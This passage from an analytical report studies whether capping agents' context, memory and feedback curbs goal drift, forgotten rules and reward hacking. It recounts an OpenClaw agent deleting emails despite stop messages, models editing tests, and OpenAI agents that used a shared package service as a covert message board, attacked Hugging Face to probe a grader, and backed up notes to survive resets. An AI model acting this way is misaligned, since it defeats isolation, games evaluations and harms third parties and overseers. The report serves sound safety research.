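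It is also unclear whether length caused the decline. Gamage favours the explanation that the policy file receives less of the model's attention as other text builds up. But a model that uses bullet points at turn 10 may imitate them at turn 16, which would be an effect of experience rather than length. Gamage acknowledges that the design can't fully separate these explanations. A further test on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B replaced the cloud tools with neutral ones whose descriptions were at least as long. Length accounted for 38% of the extra rule-breaking in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so the content of the added text mattered more.

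Gamage proposes a "safe turn depth", the point at which compliance with a rule drops below 50%. It is 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5 and 10.6 for Mistral Large 3 (95% interval 5.0 to 16.7). Deployers would end the session or restate the rules before that point, but Gamage tested neither remedy. A 50% standard is far too low for a rule about passwords. The threshold also depends on what is in the context. With the extra tools loaded, Qwen complied with the rule in only 10% of reports at turn 5, so a seven-turn cap would have achieved almost nothing.

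### The same length with a different history

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, more clearly separate the effect of context length from the effect of the agent's experience. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. In the hardest version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary aim and then had to switch to its main goal of reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents tended to keep pursuing profit after the switch.

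The researchers then replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the agents did afterward, which suggests they were copying their earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

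Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fund's goal was now profit, and messages from stakeholders pressed the agent to favour the environment. Let $S_t$ be the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal at step $t$, $M_t$ the money in stocks that don't, and $T_t$ the total budget. Drift is then

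$$\mathrm{GD}_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t}\right),$$

which is 0 when all the money follows the goal and 1 when all of it goes against it.

The newer models showed almost no goal drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the record of a 30-step run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but often didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 still did so in a harder version with a 32-step temporary goal.

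Both histories were 30 steps long, so a length cap that allowed the harmless one would also have allowed the harmful one. The effect varied with the task. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from the inherited record. Some of the drift in the fund was passive, since models in the harder version often invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

Length may still matter indirectly, because a longer context has room for more bad examples. Researchers found in 2024 that harmful examples in a prompt have more influence as their number grows. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, most models also drifted further after inheriting a 32-step phase than a 16-step one. A cap on context length would limit the number of examples, but if it drops the oldest text first, it might keep the most influential ones. Kwon and colleagues found that a model copied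 its best past attempt much more often when that attempt came last.

### Changes of manner in real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for persona drift, a change in a model's usual manner, in 57 real sessions with coding agents. At various points they copied the context, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so the question couldn't affect the session. For example, when asked for its favourite programming language, a model usually says it has no preferences, but after a long session it may pick Python. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and compared the answers on a scale from 0 to 3.

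On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real transcript than after filler of the same length, so the content must have caused the difference. Transcripts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so working transcripts in general seem to lower scores.

Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterward. Compaction didn't remove it, and the average change over 169 compactions was −0.03 points. A cap that takes effect late in a session would therefore do little about this kind of drift.

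Results for newer models vary widely. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 almost none, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. The size of the effect also depends on which model grades the answers. In the full set of sessions, five graders disagreed even about whether the average gap was positive. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which used a different measure based on internal activity in three older open models, reports that coding conversations were generally stable, while conversations about therapy and philosophy drifted most. A change of manner is not necessarily a safety failure, since an agent that says it likes Python may still follow its instructions.

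### Repeating the instructions

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether repeating a rule can replace a cap on context length. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. Many harmless exchanges later, the user asks it to resume the job but doesn't mention approval, and the agent starts deleting emails. The researchers built 103 such scenarios and ran each with a short or long history, either restating the rule in the latest request or leaving it only in the history. The table shows how often the agents completed the task but broke the rule.

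| Model | Short history, restated | Short history, not restated | Long history, restated | Long history, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

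For GPT-5.5, restating the rule worked as well as shortening the history. It also kept the agent useful. The agent safely completed 88.7% of tasks after a long history and 89.3% after a short one. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, still broke the rule in 17.5% of cases after a reminder.

Small differences in these rates add up over a long run. Shen and colleagues show that if each risky decision carries at least a probability $\epsilon$ of a violation, however the earlier ones went, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ decisions is at least

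$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If an agent makes ten such decisions, the chance is at least 73% with $\epsilon = 0.124$, while the same formula gives about 10% with $\epsilon = 0.01$. Restating the rule therefore makes a large difference, but irreversible actions still need to be checked.

The researchers in the experiment knew which rule to restate, but a deployer has to find it among everything the user has said. Shen and colleagues propose a system in which a language model records rules as users state them and restores the relevant ones when a new task arrives. A second layer checks each action against those rules before it takes effect. They observed no violations with GPT-5.5 under this system, though the action check may account for part of that result.

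Reminders work less well for behaviour that a model has to keep up continuously. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Without reminders, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a short reminder by 22–27%. Corrections written for the specific behaviour that had faded slowed it by 87%. The software removed each reminder after one reply, and scores mostly fell again between reminders.

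Ding and colleagues had more success with a single exchange of about 78 tokens, which restored the usual manner of nearly all the models they tested. The exchange stayed in the context, which may explain why its effect lasted longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) also reports that reminders reduced drift, and that drift levelled off even without them.

None of these reminders targeted reward hacking, and they would probably help less with it. Repeating a rule helps when a model has lost track of it, but a model may also break a rule it hasn't lost track of. In Zhong and colleagues' impossible coding tasks, some models edited the tests despite being explicitly told not to. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, an instruction not to repeat past attempts barely reduced copying.

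### Whether to set a cap

The measurements don't support any particular cap on context length. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals started to climb between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens of padding. Mistral Large 3 broke the bullet-point rule in half its reports at around 15,000 tokens, while Gemma 4 31B hardly broke it at all. Persona drift was present at the first checkpoint. Most of these changes were gradual, and all depended on the model and on what the context contained. No study measured how reward hacking changes with length while holding experience constant, so the case for a cap as a defence against hacking is mostly indirect.

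A cap can also remove the rules it is meant to protect if the software simply drops the oldest text. In Gamage's sessions the policy file was near the beginning, as was the request for approval in the inbox example. A deployer who sets a cap must therefore restate the rules anyway, and when the problem is forgotten rules, restating them seems to provide most of the benefit. Repeating 200 tokens of rules every ten turns adds only 20,000 tokens over 1,000 turns, or 2% of a one-million-token window.

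The better argument for a cap is that it keeps an agent within the range its deployer has tested. Tests that stop at 50,000 tokens are poor evidence of what the agent will do at 200,000, as the refusal rates of Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano show. The deployer would base the cap on its own tests of that model and task, and could raise it as those tests cover longer sessions. The tests should include histories with mistakes and successful hacks, because the newer models that managed the fund performed well across 30 steps of their own work but still went wrong when they inherited someone else's.

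## What happened in deployed and internal systems

Microsoft capped conversations for a similar reason in February 2023, soon after adding the chatbot Bing Chat to its search engine. Some early users held far longer conversations than its own testers had. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful answers in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. The company suggested that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the messages it received.

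### Bing Chat's turn limits

On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and clear the context, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Microsoft expected the limits to affect few people, because most users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

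The original limit lasted four days.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft made the first increase because users asked for it. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, the company described the cap as a response to "a handful of cases" and said many users wanted longer chats back.

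Later increases in the turn limits followed changes to the software. Bing Chat had sometimes mixed up its own answers, search results and the user's questions. A new tagging system helped it tell these apart, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported that Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin called a revised prompt a prerequisite for more turns. When the session limit rose to ten turns, a Microsoft vice president credited steady progress on quality, in a post quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023). The June limit of 30 turns per session, reported in Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023), was twice the length at which Microsoft had first noticed problems.

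Microsoft's announcements included no failure rates, so we can't tell from them whether the cap worked or whether the tagging system made it unnecessary. We also can't use the cap to separate the two causes, because a shorter session has both less text that could confuse the model and fewer messages whose tone it could copy. The reported problems were confusion and tone, so the case offers no direct evidence about reward hacking.

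### Long conversations with ChatGPT

ChatGPT had no comparable turn limit in August 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable, and parts of the model's safety training might degrade, as a conversation grew longer. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT correctly directs them to a crisis line, but many messages later it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

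Earlier that month, OpenAI had begun reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. The reminders didn't shorten the context if the user carried on, and neither did OpenAI's later changes. In September, it introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. In October, it reported that an updated GPT-5 stayed above 95% reliability in a new test of difficult long conversations.

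OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The test also has no matching result for short conversations on the same subjects, so it can't show how much length contributed to the remaining failures. Length may not be the only cause, since a person in distress may say different things after 100 messages than after two.

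### An instruction lost in compaction

A rule that exists only in the context can disappear, unlike ChatGPT's safeguards, which were in its weights and could only weaken during a conversation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue told it not to act without approval.

According to Yue's posts on X, this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary omitted the instruction. The agent started deleting emails in bulk and continued after Yue messaged it from a phone to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to end it.

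Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite the case as evidence that routine compaction can remove a safety instruction even when no attacker is involved. They also describe the agent as resisting shutdown, but Yue's account shows only that it ignored messages telling it to stop, not that it was trying to keep itself running.

The diagnosis is uncertain too, because it rests on one user's account of one session. When Yue asked about the instruction afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had broken it. This might mean compaction hadn't removed the rule, but a model may also agree that it remembers something the user has just repeated. Confirming the cause would require seeing the summary the agent was working from.

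The agent then wrote the rule into its persistent memory file. A rule stored there survives compaction as long as the software reloads the file afterwards. The small inbox was a poor test of the large one because it never triggered the compaction that seems to have caused the problem.

### Notes between separate runs

Yue's agent apparently lost an instruction that the user wanted it to keep. At OpenAI, between May and July 2026, agents kept information that the company hadn't meant them to share. Each agent started with its own context, and the software was supposed to isolate the agents from each other. But many of them fetched software packages from the same internal service and began leaving notes there.

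The main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

The earliest request OpenAI found dates from 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking for it. Other agents started finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents access to the service to let them install software, so they didn't have to break into anything.

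On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the service as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Heavy use by agents made the service unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

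Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were communicating through the service again by the following afternoon, about 19 hours after the start of the first new run that Wijk and colleagues studied. Between then and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for information that would help them pass their evaluation. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

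### Unsolved tasks and longer runs

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must break into a test program through one specified flaw. No model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

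$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Something similar happened in the impossible coding tasks and the checklist experiment. An unsolved task may still be possible, and an agent may be able to reach the correct answer to an impossible task by cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which is more than the share that no model has solved.

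OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products offer. An agent that works for longer has more time to fail at its task, search its surroundings and come across other agents' notes, so these results don't show that long contexts by themselves made the agents less safe. A shorter run might have prevented some of this behaviour by ending before the agent found the board.

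### Why clearing each context didn't isolate the agents

In the earlier notation, an agent with task $q_i$ and context $C_i$ that can also read a shared store $S$ acts according to

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_i, C_i, S),$$

where $S$ contains what other agents have written. Clearing $C_i$ leaves $S$ unchanged. The group can therefore keep learning even if every agent in it starts again from nothing, just as a single stored note can undo the benefit of frequent resets.

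The isolated computer environments in which the agents worked sometimes reset during a run. A reset returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state but left the messages it had already posted on the board. One agent found messages it had written during a period lost to a reset, and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Other agents apparently backed up their notes on the board so that the notes would survive. The resets were close to a test of isolation, although they were not designed as one, and OpenAI withheld some details about them from publication.

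Agents could also use the store to hand work from one run to another. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the older agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent became one of the main organisers. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to it, sometimes through other agents.

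OpenAI had intended these to be separate attempts at the task, but the file passed information from the first agent to the second. A deployer who counted only the second agent's own attempts would have underestimated how much experience it was drawing on.

Sharing also changes the odds of a rare discovery. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain shortcut. If they are isolated, about one agent finds it on average and the others gain nothing. If they share a store, the chance that at least one finds it is

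$$1-(1-0.001)^{1200} \approx 0.70,$$

and any agent that reads the note can then use it. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents reached some milestones together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. They also saw duplicated work, conflicts and false leads, so 1,200 connected agents were not as effective as one agent with 1,200 times the experience.

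On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, with different weights, found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the service. Replacing the model without clearing the store would therefore not have been enough to prevent this.

OpenAI found that during training, agents often first wrote to shared infrastructure as a form of external memory or to test how a system worked, rather than to cooperate or cheat. Other agents saw these notes, inferred that they weren't alone and started using the same place to communicate. A harmless record could change what the next agent did, as with the repair notes that later increased cheating.

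Auditing the agents' official memory wouldn't have caught this, because the package service wasn't meant to be memory. A deployer has to check every place where one run can leave something that another can read. Seeing the notes isn't enough, since OpenAI's staff had identified the message board in June and still let the evaluation continue.

### Learning about a grader without seeing a score

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it normally couldn't learn from its own result. The message board weakened this restriction. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others, including experiments meant to reveal how the grading worked. The volunteers were usually agents near the end of their budgets, because they had less to lose.

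Restricting feedback here left the agents uncertain about the grader, which discouraged an easy hack but led them to spend days on more ambitious ones. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so submitting the answers would have earned full marks.

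The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify 100 agents that joined the attack around its peak. It labeled about 60% as mainly trying to understand or gain access to the grader, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail and say the two goals were often hard to separate.

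The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators needed it because they had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The overall numbers of agents and messages are easier to check than its explanations of what the agents were trying to do.

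### What the weights carried forward

When OpenAI replaced the package service on 6 July for other reasons, the change also reset the shared store. Agents still established at least two new channels on 8 July, which suggests that the old messages weren't the only cause of the communication. The agent that founded the larger channel didn't know about the other.

OpenAI attributes the habit to training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This training took place while the first message board existed. During training, agents sometimes improvised ways to communicate even when the official collaboration tool was switched off, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks the habit generalised from exercises with the official tool, in which working together was useful.

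During one of the training runs behind this model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply. The model also became more likely to probe its surroundings for tools and access outside its task, and some of those attempts earned rewards.

By July, an agent could have the habit before it read any notes. Clearing the contexts and the shared store would not remove it, and neither would keeping the weights fixed. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of other models derived from it.

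How much of the July behaviour came from training remains uncertain. The new agents faced many of the same obstacles and still had a shared service, so a capable model without this history might have found the same solution. Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. Isolating the effect of training would require running the same evaluation on a similar model that had never used such a channel in training, and neither report describes doing this. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the training history, so this part of the account comes from OpenAI alone.

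### Results with the production set-up

The July agents worked without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because the evaluation was meant to measure their full hacking ability. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. The baseline used the simpler, generic prompts that OpenAI gives to research models.

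This large improvement suggests that the disposition in the weights depends heavily on the instructions and software around the model. The test changed both, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The ExploitGym instructions had already named the flaw each agent should use and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so a rule in the prompt was not enough by itself.

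"Less than 1% of baseline" is also a relative figure. If 20% of runs compromised infrastructure at baseline, the new rate would be below 0.2%, which could still mean almost 20 cases in 10,000 runs. A few cases matter more when agents share a store. Three hours after one agent posted the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there.

The test also measured only infrastructure compromises. Leaving a note often required no compromise, as in May, when the agents used access that OpenAI had given them. So the result doesn't show whether the production set-up would stop agents from using a shared service as memory. OpenAI has since removed the package service from the affected research environment and tightened the isolation between runs, which limits agents' opportunities to leave notes, whatever the model has learned.

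## What the limits cost in capability

Tighter isolation between runs also stops agents from passing on useful work, and each of the five limits can reduce capability in a similar way. The clearest way to measure the loss is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the limit. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results range from almost no loss to a loss of 90% of the score. Some models scored higher with the limit in place.

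### Resets compared with compaction

*Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the context resets in Anthropic's coding agents became "dead weight" once Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5. Compaction alone hadn't been enough for Sonnet 4.5, which could still rush to finish after the software shortened its history.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic's engineer also stopped dividing projects into one-feature stages, and the coding agent still worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music program. The engineer reported no success rates for resets and compaction on the same tasks, so the comparison is based on the engineer's reading of logs and finished programs.

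Figures are available only for compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, regardless of its compaction budget. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The newer models may also be better at searching, so the gap between models doesn't reflect summarising alone. But Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that it gained nothing from being able to continue after a summary.

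A long Pokémon game shows how note-taking can go wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote down what characters said, and two of its files about caterpillar Pokémon were nearly identical. After 14,000 steps it had 31 files and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files, three gym badges and a list of lessons from its own failures.

Writing a handover note takes the same skill as writing a compaction summary, so context resets probably reduce capability less in newer models than they did in Sonnet 4.5, although nobody has published a direct measurement.

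### A task of 400,000 tokens

Suppose an agent's task produces 400,000 tokens. In a transformer with standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a context of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons. In a single context, that is

$$\frac{400{,}000^2}{2} = 80 \text{ billion}.$$

Now suppose the deployer splits the task into eight sessions of 50,000 tokens, and each session also reads a handover note of 5,000 tokens. The total is

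$$8 \times \frac{55{,}000^2}{2} \approx 12 \text{ billion}.$$

The resets cut these comparisons by a factor of more than six. Total computation falls by less, because the rest of the model uses roughly the same computation for every token, and the handovers raise the number of tokens from 400,000 to 440,000.

Resets also lower the bill, because an agent's software normally resends the whole context at every step. If an agent takes 400 steps that add 1,000 tokens each, it rereads about 80 million tokens in a single context and about 12 million if the work is split into eight sessions. Anthropic charges 10% of the usual input price for cached tokens, so with perfect caching these would cost as much as about 8 million and 1.2 million uncached tokens.

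The real cost is whatever the handover leaves out. By the last session, the agent has produced 350,000 tokens of history, and the note has room for 1.4% of that. Suppose each of the seven handovers has a 5% chance of omitting something essential. The chance that all seven are complete is

$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70,$$

so about three runs in ten lose something that matters.

An omission that the agent notices takes little compute to repair. Redoing one session takes another 1.5 billion comparisons, and redoing all eight would bring the total to only 24 billion. An unnoticed omission is worse, because the agent may finish the project without meeting one of its requirements.

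Anthropic's hosted agent service reduces this risk by keeping a complete log of events outside the context. Anthropic notes that it is hard to know in advance which tokens later steps will need, so the software can retrieve sections of the log. Resets then reduce capability less, but a deployer who uses them to stop an agent from reusing a hack would also have to restrict what each new session can retrieve.

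### When less context works better

Agents often work less well in a single long context, which the example doesn't account for. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested this with 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website into a spreadsheet. Each request stayed the same while the material the agent had to look through grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%.

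Length is only one cause, since a larger mailbox also gives an agent more chances to miss something. Claude's window held only 200,000 tokens, so at the largest size the software had to drop older text. But in some errors, the agents seem to have become less careful. One agent checked the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another found a machine reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

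Zeng and colleagues then gave the same models several ways to manage their context, with 128,000 tokens of material to search. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Compaction | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Memory tool | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
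| Calling tools from code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

Each percentage covers 75 runs, so one run equals 1.3 points. Deletion and compaction never changed the result by more than two runs. The test is weak for GPT-5.2 and Gemini because the software applied both methods only when the context reached 200,000 tokens, and the average unmanaged run was much shorter.

Calling tools through code gave a larger improvement, with seven to ten extra successes per model. The agent writes a short program that searches the data and returns only the result, so most of the raw data never enters the context. Anthropic reports a similar effect on BrowseComp, where Opus 4.6 improved from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could filter its own tool outputs. A deployer who gives agents this ability may be able to set a much lower cap without losing performance.

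Deleting stale material from the context can also improve performance. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, a product announcement from the release of Sonnet 4.5, reports that removing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. In a 100-turn web search test, it cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have exhausted their context. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores.

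Agents may also perform worse as they make more tool calls. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, real software bugs to fix. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model, with a context of 65,000 tokens. When it could run tests freely, it produced a non-empty fix for 50 of 100 bugs, compared with 74 when its instructions limited it to one test run. It fixed 6% of bugs correctly without the limit and 14% with it.

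Lin and colleagues suggest that test output had crowded the small context. However, the agent mostly ignored its budget. It attempted 12.9 test runs per bug with the budget and 10.7 without it, so it's unclear why the budget helped.

A cap on context is more likely to hurt an agent that needs a lot of evidence at once. In the office tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 processed an average of 433,000 tokens per task, compared with 141,000 for GPT-5.2, whose window was twice as large. Zeng and colleagues attribute Claude's heavy tool use largely to its shorter window, since it had to look up information again after the software dropped it. That information was still available, but an agent that loses a record of its own failed attempts may have no way to get it back.

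### What agents lose without memory

Notes that survive a reset are worth several points in Anthropic's search tests. A memory folder improved Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, from 60.4% to 67.2%. In the company's internal search test, the memory tool and the deletion of old results together improved performance by 39%, compared with 29% for deletion alone. If these are relative gains, adding memory improved the result by about 8%:

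$$\frac{1.39}{1.29} \approx 1.08.$$

Anthropic reported no result for the memory tool by itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found a larger effect in an experiment outside the company. Their system, ACE, builds a "playbook" of lessons without changing the model's weights. The model attempts a task, works out in a second role what succeeded or failed, and in a third role turns these lessons into short entries, which ordinary software adds to the playbook.

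DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the lessons didn't come from a stronger model. The playbook raised the average score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, file and other applications, from 42.4% to 59.4%. Putting solved examples in the prompt raised it only to 46.0%. A deployer who banned the playbook would give up 17 points, or about 13 if solved examples were still allowed.

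The benefit depends on reliable feedback. The 59.4% result used correct answers while the system was building the playbook. Without them, the score was still 57.2%, because the agent could see whether its code had run successfully. Results on financial tasks were more mixed:

| Playbook | Labelling financial documents | Financial calculations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Built beforehand, with correct answers | 78.3% | 85.5% |
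| Built beforehand, without correct answers | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Updated during the test, with correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Updated during the test, without correct answers | 67.3% | 78.5% |

In the labelling task, the agent was less accurate with a playbook it had updated without seeing the correct answers than with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading lessons that enter the context when feedback is unreliable. The capability lost by restricting memory therefore depends on whether the agent gets feedback. A deployer who already withholds feedback may lose little by restricting memory too, at least on tasks like this one.

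The way a deployer restricts memory also affects how much capability is lost. In one AppWorld run with an older method, the model rewrote all its notes after every task. When the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes. A strict size limit could cause a similar loss if the model has to condense everything at once.

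ACE avoids this by adding and editing entries one at a time. Separate entries are also easier for an auditor to inspect and delete. But the system counts how often each entry proves helpful, so an entry describing a successful hack could get a high count.

Experience from real products can also be valuable. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents an agent that designs experiments in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. In a short-video setting, removing the agent's knowledge base of past industrial experience lowered its overall score by 21.4%, more than removing any other component.

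Some agents need little memory. Zhang and colleagues point out that a game with a fixed strategy may need only one reusable rule. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed two fewer of the 75 office tasks with the memory tool than without it. Notes that improve accuracy can still be unsafe, since Liang and colleagues found that notes from honest work could lead to cheating later.

### What agents lose without feedback

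The loss in capability from withholding feedback varies most. Lin and colleagues tested this on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. They told Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.5, and Codex, with GPT-5.2, not to run tests or project scripts, and did not provide the software that most tests need. The agents could still read and edit the code.

| Agent and set of 100 bugs | Fixed without running code | Fixed with unlimited runs |
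|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average loss was 1.25 points. Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 test runs per bug despite the instruction, so the researchers also blocked the test commands on the Verified set. It then fixed 63% of the bugs, four points fewer than with unlimited runs.

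None of these differences was statistically significant, but 100 bugs are too few to rule out a modest loss. Codex on the Verified set was the only case in which Lin and colleagues could show that the difference was within five points. With the restriction, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long, whereas Codex saved very little.

The agents' own tests often missed failed fixes. When the commercial agents ran tests and still failed to fix a bug, 81–100% of their fixes had passed the checks they chose. This suggests that withholding better feedback would reduce capability more.

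*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a repair agent gains from better feedback. One agent wrote a test for the bug, and the repair agent used the results to revise its fix up to five times. The repair agent couldn't edit the test. In a separate condition, it received results from reference tests that are normally hidden.

| Repair model and benchmark | No supplied test | Test written by GPT-5.6 | Reference test |
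|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

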